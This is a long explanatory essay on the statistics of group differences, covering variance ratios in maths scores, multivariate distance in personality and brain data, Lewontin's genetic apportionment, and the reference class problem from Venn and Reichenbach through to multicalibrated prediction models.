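A variance ratio for the whole population can also mislead in the other direction, because it mixes the two ends of the range and is a poor guide to the top alone. Johnson, Carothers and Deary (2008), in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, used two whole-population surveys of 11-year-olds in Scotland and found that intelligence scores vary less in the upper range than in the lower. Boys varied more than girls even in the upper range.

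*Gender Similarities Characterize Math Performance* (Hyde, Lindberg and colleagues, 2008) used far more data, from over 7 million pupils in ten American states. The average gap between boys and girls was close to zero in every grade from 2 to 11, and the variance ratio was between 1.11 and 1.21. Among white eleventh graders in Minnesota, there were 2.06 boys for every girl above the 99th percentile. Among Asian American pupils there were 0.91, but only 219 took the test, so that figure comes from about three pupils.

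Hyde and colleagues reasoned that if men outnumbered women two to one at the 99th percentile, an occupation requiring skills at that level would be about 33 per cent female, whereas engineering PhD programmes were only about 15 per cent female. They concluded that mathematics scores could not explain the imbalance. The economics blog post *Summers Vindicated (again)* (Marginal Revolution, 2008) used the same calculation to argue that scores alone would produce twice as many men as women. Both readings are fair, since a two-to-one ratio would account for about half of the gap between 50 and 15 per cent. But the calculation applies a ratio from one ethnic group in one state to a whole profession.

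The state tests also contained very few hard questions, which makes them weak evidence about the highest scorers. *Sex differences in the right tail of cognitive abilities* (Wai, Cacchio and colleagues, 2010) used a harder test on a selected group. Duke University's talent search invites seventh graders, aged about 12, who scored in the top 5 per cent on an ordinary school test to take the SAT years early. About 1.17 million took it between 1981 and 2010, in roughly equal numbers of boys and girls. The table shows the number of boys per girl at or above each of three mathematics scores.

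| Years | 500 (top 0.5%) | 600 | 700 (top 0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1985 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 13.5 |
| 1991–1995 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 2006–2010 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

The ratio of boys to girls at 700 fell by more than two-thirds in about ten years and then hardly changed, although the ratios at lower scores continued to even out. In some years no girls scored in the highest bands, so the earliest figures depend on small numbers. A later update by Makel and colleagues put the ratio at 2.5 by 2015, according to a handout for Genomics Salon's *The “Science” of Sex Differences* (2018). On the writing test, the talent search found more girls than boys at 700 or above in every year from 2006 to 2010.

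International tests show a similar pattern with smaller numbers. Baye and Monseur's *Gender differences in variability and extreme scores in an international context* compares school tests taken in dozens of countries between 1995 and 2012 and confirms that boys' scores generally vary more. In the 2012 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, boys led in mathematics by a d of 0.09 on average and 0.21 at the 95th percentile, but the sexes were level at the 5th. In reading, girls led by 0.43 on average and 0.58 at the 5th percentile.

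*Sex Differences in Mathematics and Reading Achievement Are Inversely Related* reports that the average mathematics gap stayed at 10 or 11 points over ten years of PISA, on a scale with a standard deviation of 100. *The STEM Conundrum* cites ratios of 1.7 to 1.9 boys per girl at the 95th percentile of the same tests and 2.3 to 2.7 at the 99th.

### Fixed, changing or beside the point?

Critics of the variability argument say the ratios have changed too fast to reflect anything fixed. Genes did not change between 1985 and 1995, so the fall from 13.5 to 3.9 must have another cause. Defenders can reply that the ratio then stayed near four for fifteen years, and that Hedges and Nowell found little sign that variance ratios fell over three decades. But stability does not show that a gap is biological. Hedges told the Daily Egyptian it was "equally plausible that the efforts to change things have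 been too little".

The ratios also differ between countries. Among eighth graders who took an international mathematics test in 2007, the variance ratio was 0.91 in Tunisia and 1.31 in Taiwan. The biologist Janet Mertz, who analysed these data with Jonathan Kane, told Scientific American that most of the difference between male and female performance "must reflect social and cultural factors". Discover's *More evidence that girls kick ass at math just like boys* describes related research that found as many girls as boys scoring above the 99th percentile in the countries with the greatest gender equality.

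In *Fundamental Errors in Kane and Mertz's Alleged Debunking of Greater Male Variability*, Arden and Hill (2021) replied that men can vary more in the world as a whole without varying more in every country. They give an example of two equally large countries with male-to-female variance ratios of 5 and 0.5, which combine to a ratio of 2. They also note that Kane and Mertz found 8 per cent greater male variance overall. Arden and Hill are right about the logic, and they say that they are not defending the greater male variability hypothesis. But if the ratio differs this much between countries, we can't use a figure from one country, such as Taiwan, to estimate the pool of talent in another, such as Tunisia.

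Another objection is that test scores don't measure job performance. Summers conceded that the tests predict scientific success poorly, but guessed that the abilities that do make a good engineer or chemist probably differ in spread too. He offered no data on those abilities.

How much very high scores matter also depends on the career. *The bachelor's to Ph.D. STEM pipeline no longer leaks more women than men* reports that only 18 per cent of Americans who earned bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics in 2008 had scored above 700 in SAT mathematics at school. The paper therefore gives very high scores little weight at the bachelor's level. It gives them more at the PhD level, because scores at age 12 predict who will earn a science PhD even within the top 1 per cent. But earning a PhD takes interest and encouragement as well as ability, and having one does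 not show how well a person will do the job.

Interests and barriers also affect who applies. Stevens found that the sexes differ much more in interests than in mathematical ability. Quillette's *Sex Differences Above the Neck*, a 2026 book review, gives an example from doctors, who have already passed a demanding selection. Half of young American doctors are women, but women make up 75 per cent of those in paediatrics and only 24 per cent of those in orthopaedic surgery. The review treats the even split overall as a sign of little bias against women entering medicine. It does not discuss how surgeons treat women who want to join them, so preferences and barriers could both contribute to the 24 per cent.

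Selecting people by the same bar in mathematics evens out their mathematical ability but leaves other differences largely in place. This may help to explain a finding by Lindberg and colleagues, cited in *Uncovering sex/gender differences of arithmetic in the human brain*, that boys' lead in mathematics was only d = 0.07 in general samples but 0.40 in highly selective ones. Greater male variance and the narrower spread of selected scores could together produce a d of about 0.2. The rest of the gap suggests that many of these people were selected by different bars, or for something other than mathematics.

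*The STEM Conundrum* compared the mathematics, reading and science results of 1.6 million teenagers who took PISA in 2012, 2015 or 2018 with each pupil's own overall level. Mathematics was more often a relative strength for boys than for girls, and the difference was about as large among the top 5 per cent of pupils as among the rest. *Sex differences in ability tilt in the right tail of cognitive abilities* (Wai, Hodges and Makel, 2018) found that similar differences among very able pupils had been fairly stable over 35 years and appeared in both the United States and India. If pupils choose the subject they are best at, a girl who is excellent at mathematics and even better at reading may study law, while a boy with the same mathematics score studies physics. Physics would then have fewer women, even if girls and boys were equally good at mathematics.

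## Do small gaps on many traits add up to a clear divide between groups?

Two groups can overlap heavily on each trait and still be nearly separate when all the traits are considered together. Men's and women's faces, for example, differ on average in mouth width, forehead height and eye size, but most of these gaps are smaller than a d of 1.0, too small to tell the sexes apart reliably by one feature. Yet Del Giudice notes that people who see a photograph of the whole face guess the sex correctly more than 95 per cent of the time.

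Suppose the university in the earlier examples gives ten tests instead of one. On each test, the groups average 50 and 55 with a standard deviation of 10, so d is 0.5. Within each group, scores on one test are unrelated to scores on the others. If we add up each person's ten scores, the totals average 500 and 550. The gap grows tenfold, to 50, but the standard deviation grows only by a factor of the square root of ten, to 31.6, because a person's good and bad results partly cancel out. The d for the totals is therefore 50 ÷ 31.6, or about 1.6.

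The overlap falls from 80 per cent on one test to 43 per cent on the total. Someone who guesses "higher group" whenever the total is above 525 will be right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a single test. With 100 such tests, the overlap would be about 1 per cent and more than 99 per cent of guesses would be right.

The general form of this calculation is the Mahalanobis distance, D. It measures how far apart two groups' averages are on several traits at once, in standard deviations, and allows for correlations between the traits. D = √(dᵀR⁻¹d), where d lists the standardised difference on each trait and R is the table of correlations between the traits within the groups. If the traits are uncorrelated, D is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, as in Pythagoras's theorem. For the ten tests, that gives √(10 × 0.25), or 1.58. If both groups follow normal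 curves with the same spreads and correlations, D can replace the single-trait d in the earlier formulas, so the overlap is 2Φ(−D/2).

Correlations can change the result a lot. If every pair of the ten tests had a correlation of 0.5, D would be only 0.67 and the overlap 74 per cent, because each new test would largely repeat what the others measured. But correlation increases D when each group leads on a different trait. In the 2012 PISA tests, boys led in mathematics by a d of 0.09 and girls led in reading by 0.43. If pupils' scores in the two subjects have a correlation of 0.8, D is 0.84, about twice the gap in reading alone. Few pupils are then much better at one subject than the other, so a large difference between a pupil's two scores is a useful clue to the pupil's sex.

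### How far apart are men's and women's personalities?

Psychologists have often summarised sex differences in personality by averaging the gaps on separate traits. Del Giudice, Booth and Irwing (2012), in *The Distance Between Mars and Venus*, argue that this badly understates the overall difference. In their example, two towns are 3 miles apart north to south, 3 miles apart east to west and 3,000 feet apart in altitude. The average of these figures is 2.2 miles, but the towns are 4.3 miles apart. They also object to measuring only a few broad traits. Women score higher on warmth and men on dominance, for example, and the two gaps largely cancel out in extraversion, which includes both.

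In a 1993 sample of 10,261 American adults, half of them women, the average gap between the sexes was only 0.26 across the 15 personality scales of a questionnaire called the 16PF. The largest gap was 1.34, with women scoring higher on Sensitivity, a scale that separates sentimental and tender-minded people from utilitarian and tough-minded ones.

Del Giudice and colleagues calculated D from the raw scores and then corrected it for measurement error in two ways. The simpler correction uses each scale's reliability. The other estimates the gaps on unobserved "latent" traits, which the answers measure imperfectly. The last two columns of the table are calculated from D, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

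| Scores used | D | Overlap | Correct guesses of a person's sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 1.49 | 46% | 77% |
| Corrected for reliability | 1.72 | 39% | 81% |
| Latent traits | 2.71 | 18% | 91% |
| Latent traits, without Sensitivity | 1.71 | 39% | 80% |

The paper gives 10 per cent for latent traits because it defines overlap the other way, as a share of the two curves' joint area. The 18 per cent in the table can be compared with the 43 per cent for the ten tests.

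Paul Irwing told a reporter that men and women are psychologically "almost a different species". The statistician Andrew Gelman mocked the remark on his blog, but he thought the analysis itself was a good idea if people read it purely as description (Gelman, 2012, *Controversy about average personality differences between men and women*).

Janet Hyde, who had proposed the "gender similarities hypothesis" that males and females are alike on most psychological traits, was more critical. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new research into gender differences* (2012), she said that the method "leads to uninterpretable results". In a longer comment quoted by Gelman, she pointed out that it combines the traits in whatever way makes the difference between the sexes largest, so anyone with enough personality measures can get a big difference. Gelman agreed about the arithmetic: thirty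 uncorrelated traits with a d of 0.2 each give a D of 1.1. He also found a D of 2.71 hard to interpret without comparisons, and wanted to see the same calculation for young and old people or for Democrats and Republicans.

Del Giudice replies that the combined dimension can be interpreted as how typical a person's whole profile is of men or of women. He compares it to a series of faces morphed from female to male. He concedes that adding irrelevant traits can inflate D through chance differences. To keep this inflation small, he recommends at least 100 people per trait, and the personality study had nearly 700. He also accepts that D is meaningful only for a coherent set of traits that researchers have a theoretical reason to combine.

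This is a good answer to the charge that D is a statistical trick, but the combined dimension is still hard to understand. *Statistical indices of masculinity-femininity* uses online personality data from 21,581 Americans to score their overall masculinity or femininity in two ways. For 12.6 per cent of them, one score was on the male side and the other on the female side.

Hyde also objected that the traits were self-reported, and cited a study in which boys were as distressed as girls by having an intravenous needle inserted. Del Giudice and colleagues had expected this objection, and noted that sex differences in aggression are about as large when researchers observe behaviour as when people describe themselves. Self-reports may even hide differences, they added, because a man who calls himself anxious may mean that he is anxious compared with other men. But evidence about aggression doesn't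 establish that self-reports of anxiety are accurate, and they called for comparisons with observers' ratings.

The correction for error deserves more doubt than it usually gets. Correcting for reliability raises the gap on Sensitivity from 1.34 to about 1.5, while the latent-trait model put it at 2.29. Del Giudice argues that the usual measure of reliability is flawed and that latent-trait models come close to removing error if they describe the questionnaire's structure correctly. Even if this model does, nobody can observe a person's latent traits, so someone with only the completed questionnaire could expect to guess the person's sex correctly about 77 per cent of the time, not 91.

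More recent results from uncorrected scores are lower still. *Self-reported binary gender prediction from personality traits* (Cho, Chen and Wallraven, 2026) analysed 15 similar scales from 44,324 people who had taken a free online questionnaire. D was 1.11, and the computer models predicted people's gender correctly 72 to 73 per cent of the time. Guessing "female" for everyone would have been right 60 per cent of the time. For another 18,062 people, who had taken a different questionnaire that measured only five broad traits, D was 0.68 and the models were right 64 to 65 per cent of the time, barely better than the 61 per cent for always guessing "female".

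Another objection is that one trait, Sensitivity, produces much of the 2.71. Del Giudice and colleagues answered that D is still 1.71 without it, and concluded that the other traits and their correlations were mainly responsible. But D comes from adding squares, and removing Sensitivity cuts the square of D by 60 per cent, from 7.3 to 2.9. Del Giudice later devised an index of how evenly traits contribute to D. By that index, the result is as uneven as if two or three of the fifteen traits had contributed equally and the rest nothing. He now describes the difference as "largely driven by a small subset of variables".

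The best-known result in this debate is therefore a poor example of many small gaps adding up. A better example is a set of ten personality traits that Del Giudice and colleagues reanalysed. The largest gap on any single trait was 0.49, and the ten traits together gave a D of 0.94 and an overlap of 64 per cent. That is a considerable difference, but it does not separate the groups cleanly. Eagly and Revelle (2022) take a middle position. They accept that the distance across many traits together is typically larger than the gaps on single traits, and want psychologists to recognise similarity and difference as two aspects of the same data.

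### Is there a male brain and a female brain?

In 2015 the neuroscientist Daphna Joel and colleagues examined scans of more than 1,400 brains to see whether individual brains are consistently male-typical or female-typical across regions. They chose the regions that differed most between the sexes and divided the measurements for each region into the most male-typical third, the middle third and the most female-typical third. They called a brain internally consistent if all these regions fell in the same third.

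According to Live Science's *Your Brain Is a Mosaic of Male and Female*, only 6 per cent of the brains in one analysis had all ten regions studied at the male end or all ten at the female end. In another analysis, of more than 600 young adults, the figure was 2.4 per cent, while 52 per cent had at least one region at each end. Joel and colleagues concluded that most brains are "mosaics" and that brains do not fall into a male type and a female type.

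Chekroud, Ward and colleagues (2016) soon showed, in *Patterns in the human brain mosaic discriminate males from females*, that a computer can nevertheless tell men's brains from women's. They built a statistical model from 1,166 scans and tested it on 400 others, and it identified the person's sex correctly in 93 per cent of cases. They agreed with Joel that there is no strict dichotomy, and saw no contradiction between the two findings. They compared the task to telling cats from dogs, which people can do even though no single physical feature reliably separates the two and dog breeds vary enormously.

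The ten tests show how both findings can be true. Only 0.6 per cent of the higher group score above the midpoint of 52.5 on all ten, so almost everyone in it has a mix of "higher" and "lower" results. Yet a person's total score is still enough to identify their group correctly 79 per cent of the time.

Two statistical methods gave very different results when applied to data on the hobbies and habits of 263 American students. The data covered ten activities, including boxing, golf, scrapbooking and watching talk shows, chosen because the sexes differed on each by a d of more than 1.0. One method sorted the students into two classes, each containing 90 to 93 per cent of one sex. By Joel's method, only 1.2 per cent of the same students were internally consistent. Del Giudice imagines a man who loves boxing and video games, hates talk shows and cosmetics, and dislikes golf. Joel's method would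 class him as a mosaic because of the golf alone. In simulations by Del Giudice and others, the method classed few people as consistent even when all the traits had correlations of 0.9 with one another, so a low figure from it is weak evidence that traits are poorly correlated.

In *Response to "Mosaic Brains?"*, Joel (2015) wrote that her critics' simulations "strongly support" her conclusions about the brain. Joel, Persico and colleagues (2018) took a different approach in *Analysis of Human Brain Structure*. They accepted that a scan can predict a person's sex, but asked whether a brain that is normal for one sex is unusual for the other. Their program compared each new brain with the most similar brains in a reference set from one sex, and labelled it "normal" if it was close enough to them. When the reference set contained only women's brains, new women's brains were just 1.09 times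 as likely as men's to be labelled normal.

This is good evidence that knowing someone's sex does little to narrow down what their brain looks like. It is weaker evidence against a divide, because a measure of overall similarity counts every difference between two brains, including the many that have nothing to do with sex. Similarly, across all ten tests, two members of the same group are typically 4.5 standard deviations apart and two people from different groups 4.7, so a program that used only these distances could barely tell the groups apart.

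Part of the classifiers' accuracy also comes from brain size, because men have larger brains on average. When Chekroud and colleagues statistically removed the effect of head size, their accuracy fell from 93 to 70 per cent. Del Giudice lists two later studies that also reached 93 per cent using brain scans and one that exceeded 80 per cent using electrical activity. But he also cites a 2020 study in which accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to about 60 after a more careful correction for brain volume. Simple corrections don't fully remove the effect of size, because different regions grow at different rates as brains get larger.

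*Do Sex and Gender Have Separate Identities?*, a review of the dispute, describes an analysis of 40,028 people that still found sex differences in several structural brain measures after correcting for brain and body size. But much of what makes brains easy to classify by sex seems to be one large difference, as with Sensitivity in the personality data.

### Lewontin, Edwards and human populations

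Geneticists had a similar argument decades earlier. In 1972 Richard Lewontin asked how much of human genetic variation lies between populations. *Diversity and its causes* explains that he used 17 blood groups and enzymes and sorted the world's populations into seven "races". He found that 85.4 per cent of the variation was within populations, 8.3 per cent between populations of the same race and 6.3 per cent between races. He concluded that racial classification has "virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance".

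Edwards (2003), in *Human genetic diversity*, saw "nothing wrong with Lewontin's statistical analysis of variation" but rejected that conclusion. Suppose 30 per cent of one population and 70 per cent of another carry a certain version of a gene. Then 84 per cent of the variation in that gene is within the populations, close to Lewontin's figure, and guessing someone's population from the gene will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. Now take 100 such genes. Members of one population will carry 30 of these versions on average and members of the other 70, with a standard deviation of less than 5, so almost everyone is easy to place. Yet 84 per cent of the variation in each gene is still within the populations. Edwards also showed that a cluster analysis could find the two populations without information about who belonged to which.

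Edwards was right about classification, but he went too far in denying that two people from one group are almost as different as two people from the whole world. In his own example, two members of the same population differ on average on 42 of the 100 genes, compared with 50 for two people drawn at random from the two populations combined.

In 2007 the geneticist David Witherspoon and colleagues examined how often two people from different populations are genetically more alike than two people from the same one. With 100 genetic markers they could classify people accurately, yet this still happened often, even when they compared sub-Saharan Africans with Europeans. It never happened when they used many thousands of markers and compared geographically separate populations.

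The test example has the same pattern. With ten tests, a pair from different groups will be more alike than a pair from the same group about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups were identical. With 100 tests this still happens about 28 per cent of the time, even though adding up the scores would place more than 99 per cent of people in the right group. Classification is more reliable because it compares a person with the group averages, in which individual peculiarities have cancelled out, whereas a comparison of two people is affected by the peculiarities of both.

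### Predicting the group is easier than predicting the trait

Each of the ten tests gives a little evidence about which group a person belongs to, and this evidence adds up. With 100 tests, the scores predict group membership almost perfectly. But knowing a person's group still cuts the typical error of a guess about any one score by only 3 per cent, the same as with a single test.

A typical member of the higher group scores below the lower group's average on about three of the ten tests. The group label does not show which three, even for a person whose total score leaves no doubt about their group. Likewise, identifying someone as a man from a scan with 93 per cent confidence does not make the average for men a better guide to how anxious he is.

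How well a group label predicts a trait depends on how much the groups differ in that trait, and for a few traits the difference is large. *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity* reports that Lewontin's finding still holds for the typical stretch of the genome, but that 91 per cent of the variation in skin colour is between populations. Someone who knows where a person's ancestors lived can therefore guess that person's skin colour quite well, but is far less able to guess which version of a typical gene the person carries.

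The label is also more useful for predicting a combination of traits if the gaps in those traits all run in the same direction. For the total of the ten tests, it cuts the typical error by 22 per cent. Irwing suggested that his findings may explain why men dominate engineering, because people choose careers that fit their personality. A large D supports this only if the combination of traits that draws people to engineering resembles the one that best separates the sexes, and it may not. If a job suits people who do better on the first of the ten tests than on the second, it will suit equal shares of both groups, because each group's average is the same on both tests.

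## A person belongs to many groups, so which average applies?

In the examples so far, each person belonged to one of two groups, so it was clear which average to use. Real people belong to many groups with different averages. A man of 82 is an adult, a man, and a man aged 80 or over. In the American height survey, the averages for these groups are about 168, 175 and 170.5 cm. When someone uses a group to estimate something about one of its members, philosophers call that group a reference class. The question of which group to use is the reference class problem.

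The logician John Venn described the problem in 1866, using an imaginary man named John Smith. Suppose Smith is 50, and eight out of ten men aged 50 live for another eleven years. Based on his age alone, he has an 80% chance of reaching 61. But Smith may also have consumption (tuberculosis) or come from a northern country, and each of these facts puts him in another group with its own death rate. Venn saw no logical grounds for treating any one of these groups as the right one.

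Venn thought the difficulty was mild when one group is part of another, such as consumptive men among all men. Smith, a consumptive Englishman, resembles the smaller group more closely, so its death rate is the better guide if it covers enough people. The difficulty is worse when two groups only partly overlap. In Venn's invented example, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten consumptives. Smith belongs to both groups, so the two averages support opposite answers about whether he should go there.

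Smith can learn almost nothing from the two statistics, even if both are true. If 1,000 English people and 1,000 consumptives move to Madeira and 50 people belong to both groups, the island could harm all 50 or none of them without changing either statistic. Venn would have used the statistic for consumptives, because the state of a man's lungs probably affects his health more than his birthplace does. But he pointed out that nobody could learn this from the two statistics themselves.

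An insurance company would have less trouble than Smith. Venn explained that it could charge consumptive English people either rate and still come out right in the long run, as long as the mix of customers stayed the same. In practice the mix would soon change, because consumptive English people would learn to sign up as consumptives and pay less.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

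The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a rule for solving what he called "the problem of the reference class" in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). The blog post *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes his example of a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis. To estimate the man's chance of dying, Reichenbach wrote, we should take "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics", which is much the same as what Venn had recommended.

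Most philosophers who accept this rule have thought it too obvious to need an argument, but Thorn gives one in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*. Suppose that 1 per cent of forty-year-old men die within a year, but 20 per cent of those with tuberculosis do. If we count a death as 1 and survival as 0, a doctor who gives every man with tuberculosis a 1 per cent chance of dying will have an average squared error of about 0.196. Giving them all 20 per cent lowers the error to 0.16, and no other single figure does better. Thorn proves a general version of this result for any policy of giving the same probability to people the forecaster cannot tell apart. It holds for every "proper" way of scoring accuracy, meaning one under which people expect to score best by reporting their actual beliefs.

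The proof is about accuracy across a whole class, so a narrower class can still give a worse guess about some of its members. Someone who knows only that the 82-year-old is an adult will guess 168 cm. If they then learn that he is a man, they will guess 175 cm, which is further from the average of 170.5 cm for men his age. Knowing people's sex improves guesses about men in general, but it makes guesses about very old men worse unless their age is also known.

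Thorn's result also assumes that the frequencies are known exactly, but narrower classes usually contain fewer people, so their frequencies are less certain. A death rate of 20 per cent has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points if it comes from 10,000 patients, and about 16 points if it comes from 25. Reichenbach's rule does not specify how reliable the statistics must be, so two careful doctors could stop at different classes. If they kept narrowing the class, they would reach one that contained only the patient. Its death rate is either 0 or 100 per cent, and nobody knows which until the year is over. Thorn sets this class aside because there is usually no information about it.

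The rule does not help with Smith's trip to Madeira. Neither English people nor consumptives are the narrower class, since neither group contains the other. Consumptive English people are a narrower class than both, but Smith has no statistics about them. Philosophers have mostly followed Reichenbach in holding that no conclusion follows in such a case. Thorn disagrees, arguing in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* that a reasonable and informative conclusion is often possible even without data on the people who belong to both groups.

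### Is this only a problem for frequentists?

Reichenbach was a frequentist, meaning he took a probability to be the frequency of something within a class. Critics have often treated the reference class problem as a fatal objection to frequentism. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the main rival theories of probability have the same problem.

Some of these theories define a probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, so we have to choose the set-up, such as a man of 50 or a man of 50 with tuberculosis in Madeira. In the classical theory, we find a probability by counting equally likely cases, and the answer depends on how we divide up the cases. In logical theories, a probability measures how strongly evidence supports a claim, so it depends on which evidence we include.

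Subjectivists take probabilities to be degrees of belief. They can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, but Hájek calls such theories "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions. If subjectivists require beliefs to match known frequencies, they again have to choose a reference class. Jonathan Fuller suggested that doctors treat a patient's probability as a degree of belief. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) similarly objects that doctors would still have to decide which objective considerations to base it on.

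Hájek divides the reference class problem into a metaphysical problem, about what Smith's probability of reaching 61 really is, and an epistemological one, about which probability we should use when we decide what to believe or do about him. He thinks the metaphysical problem disappears if we treat conditional probability as basic. Textbooks usually define the probability of A given B as the probability of both divided by the probability of B, which makes unconditional probabilities come first. For Hájek, every probability is the probability of one thing given another. Smith's chance given that he is English and his chance given that he is consumptive are then answers to different questions, so they do not conflict. (Whether Smith also has a probability of his own, apart from any group, is a further dispute.)

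This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks that one of the figures must be false. It can be true both that 75 per cent of American men are taller than 170 cm and that only about 43 per cent of all adults are. But Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains. An insurer has to charge Smith one premium. It could try to use everything it knows about him, but it rarely has the death rate among people who share all those facts.

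### Alfred and the unpaid tickets

A legal puzzle shows how much the figures for a person's different groups can differ. *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* (Bolinger, 2018) discusses a case that L. Jonathan Cohen invented in 1977. In Bolinger's version, 500 people are watching an event but only 25 have paid, so there is a 95 per cent chance that a spectator called Alfred did not pay. Civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely than not, yet it seems wrong to fine Alfred on this evidence alone.

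In 2025, Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert, who study the theory of prediction, discussed another version, which they credit to Bolinger. In it, Alfred is a Canadian and a former Boy Scout, and he belongs to three groups with very different records.

| Group | Members | Paid | Chance that a member did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spectators | 1,000 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Former Boy Scouts | 10 | 9 | 0.10 |
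| Canadians | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |

Roth and Tolbert use the case to show that different classes can support incompatible conclusions. They add that there are no data on Canadian former scouts, because Alfred is the only one. But the numbers in this version happen to show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, yet only ten people paid in total, so someone must have been counted twice, and only Alfred belongs to both groups.

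If 2,000 people attended and 20 of them paid, the three probabilities are unchanged, but we can no longer tell from the numbers whether Alfred paid. We could still estimate the chance that he did by assuming that being a scout and being Canadian are unrelated, both among the people who paid and among those who didn't. We would then expect 0.9 Canadian scouts among the 20 who paid (9 × 2 ÷ 20) and about 0.0005 among the 1,980 who didn't (1 × 1 ÷ 1,980), so the odds that Alfred paid would be about 1,800 to 1.

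His chance of not having paid is then about 0.06 per cent, far below all three figures in the table. So it would be a mistake to average the figures for the classes, or even to assume that the best estimate lies between them. The 0.06 per cent is also unreliable, because it depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two facts are unrelated, and nobody can test that with only one Canadian scout.

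### The uniform at the Cosmos Club

Alfred's judge has no statistics for the combination of facts that matters, but in a well-known real case the relevant combination was in plain view. In 1962 the historian John Hope Franklin became the first African American member of the Cosmos Club, a private club in Washington. *ABC's of John Hope Franklin* (Ayee, 2015) describes a dinner he gave there in 1995, the evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. When he went to the entrance to look for some of his guests, an elderly white woman handed him her coat check and demanded that he fetch her coat. Franklin politely told her that all the attendants wore uniforms and that any of them would be happy to help her.

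The philosopher Tamar Gendler, whom Bolinger quotes, pointed out that the woman's assumption fitted the statistics. The club had very few black members, and nearly all of its many attendants were black. If 19 of the 20 black men in the building were attendants, one chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of being an attendant.

But if every attendant wore a uniform, no man in a suit was an attendant, whatever his race. Reichenbach's rule works well here because it favors the narrower class of black men in suits over black men in general. The woman could have had the statistics on race right and still have used the wrong class. Roth and Tolbert also conclude that she should have gone by Franklin's clothes. Bolinger goes further and argues that she would have been wrong to take him for an attendant even if it was highly probable, partly because such mistakes harm the people who repeatedly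 suffer them.

A uniform isn't always better evidence than race. Bolinger imagines a Halloween party at another club, where all the staff are white and Franklin, who is black, comes dressed in a staff uniform as a joke. Everyone else in uniform is on the staff. A guest who sees Franklin can place him in two classes that support opposite conclusions, much like Smith's. Bolinger thinks that a woman who hands him her coat check at this party does nothing wrong, because he chose to wear something that everyone takes as a sign that the wearer is on the staff. That is a reason to excuse her, but it doesn't show how likely it was that a black man in uniform worked there.

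### Two models that disagree

Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes predictions about many people. Suppose a hospital uses a statistical model to estimate each patient's probability of being readmitted. The hospital doesn't have to choose one reference class, because it can check the model against many. A model is multicalibrated for a list of groups if, in every group on the list, its average prediction is close to the share of people to whom the event happens. The groups can overlap, so the same predictions might have to be right on average for women, for patients over 60 and for women over 60, as long as each group is large enough to measure.

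Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 and showed how to build such a model. If the predictions for some group are too high or too low on average, the hospital shifts them all by the same amount. Each correction reduces the model's squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop.

Two models can pass this check and still disagree. In the invented example below, there are 250 patients in each row.

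| Patients | Model A | Model B | Actually readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Older men | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Younger women | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Older women | 50% | 10% | 40% |

Both models predict an average of 30 per cent for men, women, younger patients and older patients, which is the share of each group that came back. But the two models' predictions for each patient differ by 40 percentage points.

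The solution is to treat the patients for whom the models' predictions differ as a new reference class. Model A gives higher predictions than Model B for the 500 younger men and older women. It predicts that 250 of them will return, while Model B predicts 50, so at least one model must be wrong by 100 patients or more. 200 return, so both models are wrong, and the hospital can correct each of them. After it does the same for the other 500 patients, the two models' predictions match. The corrections reduce the average squared error from 0.21 for Model A and 0.29 for Model B to 0.20 for both.

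This procedure comes from *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022), by Roth, Tolbert and Scott Weinstein. They proved that, with enough data, two models that fit the evidence equally well cannot differ substantially about a large share of people. Suppose the hospital wants its models to agree to within 5 percentage points for 95 per cent of patients. If the models are fairly accurate to begin with, Roth and Tolbert estimate that the hospital needs roughly 34,000 records, ignoring constant factors.

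*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) tested the procedure on five datasets common in fairness research, including records of reoffending and credit. The study paired models that were about equally accurate but made conflicting predictions, and the procedure quickly made the models in each pair almost identical. The speed is the useful finding, because the proof already guaranteed that the models would come to agree.

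None of this determines the probability for one patient. Both corrected models give a younger man a 40 per cent chance of readmission. If the hospital also recorded who lives alone, it might find that 60 per cent of the younger men who live alone come back and 20 per cent of the others do. The old prediction would still be right on average for younger men, but it would be too low for those who live alone and too high for the others. The hospital can't tell whether one man's chance was 40 or 60 per cent by waiting to see if he comes back, because he might or might not come back in either case. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* explicitly does not claim to produce "correct" probabilities for individuals. The procedure wouldn't help Alfred's judge either, because there is no large group of Canadian scouts to count.

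### Does using sex or race need a reason?

Someone who judges a woman by the average for women has chosen one of many reference classes and needs a reason for that choice. A woman who works as an engineer at Google also belongs to the groups of engineers and of people who passed Google's interviews. The average for all women may be as poor a guide to those groups as it was to the risk attitudes of women with MBAs.

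Bolinger makes the same demand about race, arguing that we may base our confidence about a person on a group's statistics only if we are justified in treating that group as the relevant one. The philosopher Sarah Moss says that to make a prediction about a tumour, it is enough to know that tumours of its size and shape share the causes that matter. Some philosophers require more when the prediction is about a person, because people can choose to act differently from the rest of their group. Bolinger is more moderate and accepts that group membership can sometimes be strong evidence when social or natural causes affect most of a group's members.

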